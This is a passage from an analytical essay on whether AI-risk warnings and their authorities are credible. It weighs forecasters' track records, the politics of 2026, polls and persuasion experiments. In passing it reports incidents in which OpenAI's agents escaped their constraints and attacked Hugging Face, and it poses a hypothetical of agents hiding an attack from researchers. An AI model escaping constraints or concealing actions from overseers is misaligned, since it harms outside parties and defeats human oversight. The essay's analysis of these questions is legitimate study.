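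Part of the industry then changed sides. In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for a slowdown, and President Trump rejected the idea two days later (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Trump called the risks a hoax and efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News (2026), *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that he also asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies. It's a good question, but its premise contradicts his own adviser, Sacks, who thinks such regulations would help Anthropic. Basu lists an elite class of experts "telling him no" among the things that drew Trump to the other side. That suggests prominent warners can provoke a populist politician, but Trump had favoured rapid AI development from the start, so they didn't create his opposition.

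Two weeks later the president invited the same industry to lunch. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path to self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions open. Ng had feared rules so strict that they would crush small developers. Instead, a president who said he didn't believe the warnings gave the companies almost no rules, which is much closer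 to what Stoller had feared.

The New Indian Express attributes the souring mood in Washington to voters who feared for their jobs and to a run of incidents, beginning with the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their constraints. That explanation is more convincing than the prestige of the people giving the warnings, because Hinton and Bengio had been saying much the same thing for three years, while the incidents were new. Experts still mattered, because people had to decide whether an agent's break-in to a website was a bug or an early sign of something worse, and the safety field already had an interpretation.

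Trump moved a little further toward guardrails that autumn. Before meeting Xi Jinping in September, he expected no new guardrails and said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". He didn't say what the guardrails were, and China's short record of the meeting adds little.

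## The record of past predictions

By autumn 2026 the AI safety field could cite real incidents, but its critics had spent years pointing out that nothing terrible had happened. In late 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, told a panel of AI experts that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world, and people were starting to discount the warnings. Ball (2026) repeats the charge in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, under a subheading stating that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Ball also thinks Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction was "plucked out of thin air". If the charge is right, it matters a good deal, since Goldman thought track records may be the best evidence a novice can get.

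Critics often count precautions as failed predictions, but a precaution can be sensible even if the harm it guards against never happens. Suppose a company thinks that releasing a model has a 5 percent chance of doing harm 30 times as bad as a delay. The expected harm is 1.5 times as bad as the delay, so the company should wait, even though 19 times out of 20 the delay will turn out to have been unnecessary. A precaution can still be a mistake if its downsides are too great for the risk that people had reason to expect.

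### Hinton and the radiologists

Critics of Geoffrey Hinton often cite a remark he made on stage in Toronto in 2016. In Inside Story's version, he said: "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet.

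Ten years after Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, the profession is doing well. The Mayo Clinic employed 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that American radiology jobs will grow by 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

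Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his prescription. The prediction was about how well machines would read images, so the number of radiologists doesn't test it. The prescription made sense only if hospitals were about to need far fewer radiologists, and that was plainly wrong. It may also have done some harm, since a young doctor wrote in The New Republic that at least a few acquaintances had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Hinton has since conceded that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected the change too soon, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He now thinks AI makes radiologists more efficient and more accurate.

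This prediction was false, but Hinton was describing a success for AI and still thought general AI was decades away, so it was hardly a false alarm about catastrophe. He knew what neural networks could learn but was wrong about what hospitals would do with them. That is a reason to doubt his claims about how AI will affect the world more than his claims about what it will be able to do.

### The model OpenAI held back

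In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It wrote, "We are not releasing the trained model," and cited concerns about malicious uses such as fake news and spam. It published a much smaller version immediately and larger ones over the following months. In November it released the full model and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

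In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 as a precaution against misuse. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right, and made no prediction about extinction. Headlines nevertheless described an AI too dangerous to release, and people still cite the episode as the field's first false alarm. The precaution did little harm, because it delayed outside researchers' access by about nine months to a model that soon became obsolete. Those researchers could reasonably complain that OpenAI had overrated its own product, but the absence of a disaster alone doesn't show this, since OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible.

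Other precautions look less justified in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposed outside audits and strict security for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations. Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download, had already passed that threshold without causing noticeable harm. The proposal isn't a failed prediction, but people have reason to ignore a group's next threshold if its earlier ones were repeatedly too low.

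A precaution that works can also make the warning look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing the "millennium bug", which made old software misread the year 2000. When the New Year passed quietly, many people concluded that there had never been a problem.

### A scenario with a year in its title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone in mid-2030 with biological weapons and drones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had good credentials for this kind of forecasting. In a similar scenario from 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had foreseen chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million.

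The team called the story "our best guess", but 2027 was only the mode of their forecasts, the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving, were later. Someone can give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledged this at the time, answering "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really expected things to move so fast. But the team put the year in the title and did not add a note about the mode to the scenario itself until seven months later.

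In January 2026 newspapers reported that the team had postponed the end. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave the new date for superintelligence as 2034. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that reporters had compared the old mode with a new figure of a different kind, and one based on a colleague's assumptions instead of Kokotajlo's. His own median had moved by two or three years. It has moved a lot over the years, as the project's records show:

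| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| April 2025 | 2028 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier |

AI Futures Project also graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which put actual progress at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. The team had expected a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best model got 74.5. It had expected the leading company's annualised revenue to reach $18 billion, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. In August, AI Futures Project (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, but acknowledged that the chapter in which China merges its AI companies into one national project appeared to be wrong. The team may have graded its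 own work generously, and the percentage depends on which measures it includes, but few forecasters in this debate have published predictions that are so easy to check.

The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect an AI that can replace all human AI researchers in 2027, and they give AGI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Others were shortening their forecasts too. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the next year.

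These revisions went both ways, contrary to the claim that the doomsday date always recedes. But in August even the team's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. This was a bad miss, though in the opposite direction to the one critics usually complain about, and the team's model may well be wrong again. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are now updating too quickly, because METR measured the speed of AI research, not whether it will soon lead to superintelligence.

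Since August, the forecasts have applied only if AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. If governments slow it down, as the team wants, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecasts were right.

### Extinction by a certain date

The predicted date of at least one well-known extinction warning has passed, although the warning was about advanced nanotechnology rather than AI. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about 20, argued that this technology would probably arrive by 2010 and would kill everyone by default. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, cited this in 2022 as a reason to defer less to Yudkowsky. It is some evidence that Yudkowsky is prone to predicting extinction, but probably not much, because he later disowned many of his early views.

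The dates given in the best-known warnings about AI haven't arrived yet. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave about a 50 percent chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. Hubinger's figure covers the decade to 2036, and Jacob Coxon's colleagues were talking about the end of this decade. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. His warning has the earliest date, but "potential" doesn't specify a probability, so if nothing has happened by the end of 2027, neither the critics who call it a false alarm nor the defenders who call it a precaution will be clearly wrong.

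The people who signed the pause letter of March 2023 did not predict a catastrophe within six months. Critics still often cite the letter as another false alarm, because no leading company paused and no catastrophe followed.

Some predictions about what AI would be able to do by a given date have clearly failed. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this "mostly false". Anthropic has forecast AGI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected that forecast to be clearly false by the middle of the year.

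### What the sceptics said wouldn't happen

Some sceptics' predictions were worse than Hinton's. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. If LeCun replied that a right answer doesn't prove understanding, his prediction would be hard to disprove.

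In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and expected them to resist AI for several years at least. The best model then solved 2 percent of the test. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7 percent. (Tao had seen only some of the hardest problems, so this doesn't quite refute him.)

Many people who doubt that AI will soon take over AI research think it lacks "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. This is hard to test, but in August 2026 the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at it, at least on tasks with checkable answers. A sceptic responded to *AI 2027* with opposite forecasts in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, including that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's estimate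 makes this look doubtful a year before the deadline, although "meaningfully" is open to interpretation. In 2016, 92.5 percent of AI fellows told Oren Etzioni that superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come, a forecast that can't be proved right before 2041.

People who worry about AI have done reasonably well by comparison. At the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter on AI, made forecasts for the year. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI found that their median forecasts were nearly exact for FrontierMath (40 percent) and a little too high for fixing software bugs (88 percent forecast, 80.9 actual). They were too low for a test of hacking skills (62 percent, against 82) and far too low for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI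 ($16 billion, against $30.4 billion). Their most alarmist error was expecting 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

### Why survival settles so little

Counting hits and misses is a crude way to judge forecasters, because someone who said 51 percent and someone who said 99 percent get the same credit. Forecasters often use the Brier score instead. It is the average of

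(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50 percent. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain on Monday and again on Tuesday, and it rains only on Monday. She scores 0.04 for Monday and 0.64 for Tuesday, an average of 0.34. A colleague who said 60 percent both times scores 0.16 and 0.36, an average of 0.26. He wins because he was less confident on the day they were both wrong.

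The Brier score does little to distinguish between forecasts of extinction when humanity survives. A forecaster who gave extinction a 10 percent chance scores 0.01 and one who gave it 1 percent scores 0.0001, both close to the perfect score of 0. Survival lowers the odds that the first forecaster is the better guide by only about 9 percent (0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.91).

If the 10 percent covers ten years and the danger is spread evenly, one year of survival lowers the estimate by less than one percentage point. If the danger comes mostly at the end, when AI is most capable, surviving the early years is even weaker evidence against the estimate. Roose's observation that the world still hasn't ended is therefore true, but it is almost no evidence against Hinton's or Hubinger's estimates.

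Failed predictions of catastrophe would be a good argument against further warnings if there were enough of them. If one forecaster gave each of 32 separate dangers a 10 percent chance, another gave each a 1 percent chance, and none of them came to pass, the evidence would favour the second forecaster by about 21 to 1. A single failure is strong evidence against a very confident forecaster. If someone gave a 95 percent chance of extinction by a date that has passed, the evidence would favour a forecaster who said 1 percent by about 20 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly that confident, but their prediction is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, so it cannot be refuted until somebody does.

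### Superforecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, that was meant to test whether people who disagree about extinction could persuade each other. It brought together experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, first within their own group and then with the other group.

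The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Months of argument hardly changed either group's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 150 times the sceptics' 0.12 percent. Together, the two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

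By September 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the two groups. Both had badly underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
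| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, these figures give Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both groups would have done much better by answering 50 percent every time. On the Olympiad question alone, their scores differ by 0.12. That is about 12 times the difference there would be, if humanity survives, between the scores for a 10 percent forecast of extinction and a 1 percent forecast.

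The experts' greater accuracy on AI may not mean that they understand it better or that people should prefer their 3 percent estimate. Experts also expected faster progress in green technology, and were less accurate there than the superforecasters. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters said $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. Perhaps experts in any technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, and AI happens to be the one that did. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change.

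The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants' accuracy was related to how worried they were about the long run. The correlations were all close to zero, so nobody can currently use this tournament to argue that good forecasters share their view. The check could have missed a modest link, because it used only 38 questions, many about things that rarely happen or change slowly.

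### From capabilities to catastrophe

The argument for AI risk has five steps, and a good record of predicting AI capabilities is evidence about the first, that AI becomes highly capable. On that step, Kokotajlo's record is a reason to trust him somewhat more, and LeCun's is a reason to trust him somewhat less. Their records don't show whether training gives AI systems the wrong goals, or whether people could stop such systems.

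How much the unexpectedly fast progress in AI should worry a sceptic depends on why she was unworried before. If she thought the danger was small because powerful AI was a century away, the last few years have removed most of her reason. But suppose she gave a 75 percent chance that AI surpasses people by 2100, and a 0.5 percent chance that it then kills everyone. Her estimate of the risk was 0.375 percent, almost exactly the superforecasters' figure. If she is now certain that such AI is coming, her estimate rises only to 0.5 percent. Her mistake about the speed of AI, even if it was a large one, gives her no reason to agree with Hinton.

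Forecasts of how AI systems behave would be a better test of the later steps. Before July 2026, for instance, people could have given a probability that a company's agents would attack an outside firm and hide the attack from the researchers. A forecaster who had repeatedly got such questions right would deserve more trust on loss of control than one who had predicted test scores. Even so, a hidden attack is a long way from the end of humanity.

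## What polls and experiments show about trust and persuasion

Polls might show whether relying on famous names has damaged the AI safety field's credibility with the public, but they measure three different things: whether people believe that AI could destroy humanity, how far they trust the scientists and companies who make it, and whether they think the executives who warn about it are sincere. A woman could consistently say that the danger is real, that she trusts nobody who works on AI, and that Sam Altman talks about extinction to sell shares. Whether a pollster counted her as a success or a failure for the field would depend on whether the poll asked only about the danger or only about trust.

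### Trust in "scientists studying AI"

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared Americans' opinions of AI scientists with their opinions of climate scientists and of scientists in general. Respondents rated 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements belong to five factors:

- Credibility: the scientists are competent and trustworthy, and they share my values.
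- Prudence: they don't cut corners, feel superior or replace old problems with new ones.
- Lack of bias: they reach unbiased conclusions in their own area and can overcome human and political biases.
- Self-correction: they prevent fraud and take responsibility for mistakes, and peer review catches their errors.
- Benefit: their findings help the country and people like me.

The respondents came from a panel that represents US adults. Walter and colleagues surveyed 1,538 of them in November 2023, when they asked about climate scientists, 1,555 in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025. These are some of the average scores, where a higher number is always a better opinion:

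| Statement | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Don't cause unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Americans think AI scientists are fairly competent but don't much trust them. In 2024 polling by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 49 percent of respondents agreed that AI scientists are competent and 28 percent that they are trustworthy, compared with 70 and 59 percent for scientists in general. Twelve percent had a lot or a great deal of trust in AI scientists to act in the best interest of people like them.

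Walter and colleagues attribute AI scientists' poor rating mainly to prudence, and specifically to the belief that AI science has unintended consequences, the statement on which AI scientists scored lowest. But the public doesn't think scientists in general are very prudent either. On average across the statements in each factor, AI scientists trail scientists in general by 0.52 points on benefit, 0.46 on credibility and only 0.23 on prudence. The largest gap on any single statement is 0.59 points, on trustworthiness. Because a careless scientist can still be honest, a gap in trustworthiness looks worse than one in prudence for a field that asks people to take its word.

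These figures, however, don't show whether people believed the warnings. The survey asked about "scientists studying AI", which includes both engineers who build chatbots and researchers who think nobody should build them. Hinton could belong in either group. Someone who believed the warnings would presumably agree, as 59 percent did in 2024, that AI scientists create unintended consequences and replace old problems with new ones. A persuasive warning would therefore lower the score, and so might a warning that made its author look foolish.

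The answers may also say more about the technology than about the people. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults about using AI in science and technology, without mentioning scientists. About 70 percent expected harmful unintended consequences. (52 percent also expected valuable ones.)

The Annenberg figures also cannot show a loss of trust, because nobody asked the same questions about AI scientists before the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. AI scientists' ratings hardly changed between 2024 and 2025.

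### Newer figures on trust

The most recent large survey on trust, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, covered 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. Forty-six percent had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, almost exactly the same as in late 2024. Over that period, Democrats' confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent, while Republicans' rose from 45 to 56 percent. The researchers recruited people online through quotas instead of drawing a random sample. "Confidence in AI" is also vaguer than confidence in a person, since it could mean trust in the machine, the company or the engineers.

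People don't seem to want companies to look after safety alone. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Rutgers found that 59 percent favoured strict regulation, while 25 percent wanted as little as possible. These answers are also ambiguous, because someone could want independent standards because they distrust the companies or because they believe the companies' own warnings.

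The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed Americans about AI twice in 2026. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers jobs, privacy, children's safety, regulation and data centres, but includes no question about trust in AI scientists. So the centre with the best measure of that trust published no new data on it in the months before the warnings became front-page news.

### A quarter of Americans, or three-quarters

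Polls on belief in the danger are far more common, and their results depend heavily on the wording. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. News reports described the combined 63 percent as about two-thirds.

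Earlier that summer, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which just 27 percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. YouGov (2023) had used a third wording, asking how concerned people were that AI might wipe out the human race. YouGov (2025) asked about the same worry twice more. Side by side, the results look like this:

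| When | Source | What respondents said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that it will end the human race | 43% |
| March 2025 | YouGov | The same | 37% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | The same | 43% |
| May–June 2026 | Jain | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of it | 27% |
| September 2026 | The Express Tribune | At least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity | 63% |
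| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could truthfully say that it is unlikely, that the risk is moderate and that she is concerned. She would count as unworried in June and worried in September without changing her mind, so the last three rows don't show that belief more than doubled over the summer.

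People also readily rate catastrophes as likely. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 44 percent of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70 percent said the same of nuclear weapons, 62 percent of an act of God and 25 percent of an alien invasion. In a different YouGov survey, 41 percent worried that *a technology* would end the human race. That is close to the usual figure for AI, so some of the concern about AI may be a general unease about technology that has little to do with anything Hinton said.

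Most people who think AI is likely to cause extinction don't seem to act on that belief when they vote. In Jain's poll, more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely, or 25 percent of all voters, didn't choose AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain's headline that they "don't care" is too strong, since someone might fear AI and still care more about this month's rent, or think that no politician will do anything about it. But the result suggests that many of them hold the belief loosely, which makes it a poor sign of the credibility of the people who spread it.

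### Do people think the warnings are sincere?

Politico's pollsters also asked why AI leaders warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half of respondents thought the leaders believe the warning. Twenty-six percent thought it was marketing, meant to make the leaders' products seem more powerful or important, an accusation that had appeared in the press for years.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, calls the sceptics a loud minority and concludes that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying". That goes a bit too far, because people can think Dario Amodei is sincere and still think he is wrong. And if 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk but only about 50 percent thought the leaders sincere, then at least about 13 percent saw the risk but did not say the leaders were sincere. These people got their belief from someone else, from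 films, or from using the products. "Terrified" also poorly describes a majority that includes the 26 percent who called the risk moderate.

This is the only one of the polls that measures whether people think those giving the warnings are sincere. Its question was about the heads of companies, whose motives people have most reason to suspect, and not about Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or researchers at nonprofits. The poll also gives only one reading, so it can't show whether opinion has changed. If 40 percent had called the warnings marketing in 2023, the field's credibility would have improved a good deal since then, and if 10 percent had, it would have suffered.

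### Liberals moved and conservatives didn't

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the most informative comparison over time. The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

Concern about existential risk rose by 19 points among liberals and did not change among conservatives. If the appeal to authority had discredited the idea, concern should have fallen in at least one group, so the result counts against the simplest version of that charge. It also counts against the idea that prominent scientists simply persuaded the public, since conservatives heard of the same open letters and the same Nobel Prize.

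Liberals may have listened to the scientists because they trust scientists more than conservatives do. Walter and colleagues found that in 2025 liberals rated scientists in general 0.85 points higher than conservatives did. But they rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher, and political ideology explained only 2 percent of the variation in ratings of AI scientists. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summary, *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter said that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

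Party loyalty seems a better explanation. President Trump has backed rapid AI development since he returned to office, and the industry's leaders have often appeared beside him. This gives liberals who dislike Trump a new reason to dislike AI, and conservatives who like him a reason not to worry. It fits the Rutgers survey, in which Democrats and Republicans swapped places. It would also explain why conservatives' concern stayed level, if the warnings raised it while the president lowered it.

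The split has become visible quickly. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found that Democrats, Republicans and independents were almost equally likely to call AI at least somewhat risky for society (between 84 and 87 percent). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that by 18–21 September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious. Comparing the two surveys exaggerates the speed of the change, because a question about "very serious" risks reveals differences that "at least somewhat risky" hides. The parties still largely agree on regulation, with 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans in the Rutgers survey wanting it to be strict.

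### What else changed in those years

Several things besides party changed along with the warnings. By August 2026, 72 percent of Americans had used a major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024. Using AI may itself make people worry. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63 percent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. But in the Annenberg centre's summer 2026 survey, heavy users were the least likely to expect AI to be bad for the country (29 percent, against 54 percent of non-users). Perhaps people who use AI a lot are more impressed by it, which makes them more hopeful about the next ten years and more nervous about what it eventually leads to.

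People also had ordinary grievances about AI. Fifty-eight percent of Annenberg's respondents expected it to hurt employment. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent between the spring and summer surveys, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country didn't change significantly. The share of Americans who said they were angry about AI had grown from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent by August 2026, before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. There were also incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face in July.

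The Politico poll began five days after Coxon's thread and one day after Amodei called for a slowdown, so it is tempting to credit them with its results. But Politico's pollsters would have needed to ask the same question in August to show that anything had changed. Even a repeated question often settles less than it seems to. YouGov's figure rose by six points between March and June 2025, and the margin of error in June was about four points. If the March survey had a similar margin, the margin on the difference is

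√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

so the rise is barely larger than chance could produce.

Even perfect polls could not isolate the effect of authority, because everyone in the country was exposed to the warnings, the products, the incidents and the president at the same time. A researcher would need to compare them with a similar group who heard the reasons for concern but not the famous names, and no such group exists outside an experiment.

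Polls could at least show whether trust in the AI safety field has gone up or down if pollsters asked about researchers who warn of severe harm from AI separately from engineers who build it, and repeated both questions every few months. The Annenberg centre could do this well because it can track whether individuals change their minds. Of the 1,330 people who took part in its spring 2026 survey, 1,241 answered again in the summer. If pollsters had asked about trust in these researchers before September, it would have been possible to compare the same people's answers before and after Coxon's resignation, but no published poll had included such a question.

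### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 completed an anonymous survey before and after.

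Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. That overstates the change, because people chose between bands such as "40–60%" and "60–80%" and the median could only move by a whole band. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

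The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row describes only two people who lowered their estimates, so it is weak evidence that experts found the talk unconvincing. The rest of the pattern is statistically solid and is roughly what one would expect if argument screens off authority, that is, if people who already know the reasons learn little from hearing an eminent person repeat them.

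But the pattern would look the same if the newcomers had simply deferred to the speaker. They heard the president of a research institute on a Harvard stage, and most of them had nobody else's opinion to compare with his. Their confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, a large increase for one evening on a question that specialists have argued about for twenty years. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but it may equally reflect Soares's skill as a speaker.

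The event had no comparison group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with Soares, whom they had just heard speak. Forty people filled in only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the results from the remaining 89 would make the event look more persuasive than it was. Soares also co-wrote the book and the study. These problems don't make the result wrong, but an organiser can't tell from it whether the audience responded to the argument or to Soares.

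Before the talk, 93 percent of the 89 people already agreed with the exact wording of the May 2023 extinction statement. In July 2023, 70 percent of US voters agreed with it, and in 2024 only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did, so the audience wasn't typical even of Harvard.

### Ten arguments, and one about music

AI Impacts came closer to comparing authority with reasons. It tested ten arguments for existential risk, including one from expert opinion, on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person gave a p(doom), read one argument, rated how compelling it was and gave a p(doom) again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. The group found this interesting because it is the argument that people "are constantly pointing at in public".

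The arguments that performed best were about familiar human processes getting out of control. In these arguments, AI might help people build catastrophic weapons, give some people the power to impose a future that others would hate, or speed up events until nobody can keep track. Arguments about hostile new agents, which are closer to Joseph Carlsmith's, performed less well.

There are good reasons not to believe this result yet, but if it is right, the field has been opening its public case with its weakest arguments for a decade.

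The most important caveat is that the argument put the typical expert's estimate between 0.4 and 5 percent, while participants had started with a median of 11 percent and a mean of 24 percent. A person who began at 11 percent and trusts experts should lower her estimate when she learns that they say 5. If she moved halfway, to 8 percent, the survey would record a failure of the argument from authority, even though she had deferred to the experts. One reader suggested much the same explanation in the comments. The argument's poor showing may therefore mean either that people ignored the experts or that they listened to them.

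The survey was also small for comparing individual texts, with about 45 people reading each of the eleven in the main round. Overall, 20 percent of readers raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it, a net effect of 5 points. The margin of error on the net effect for a single text is about 17 points either way, so most of the ranking could be luck.

The eleventh text was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It did poorly at raising readers' estimates of the risk, though better than the argument from expert opinion. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise.

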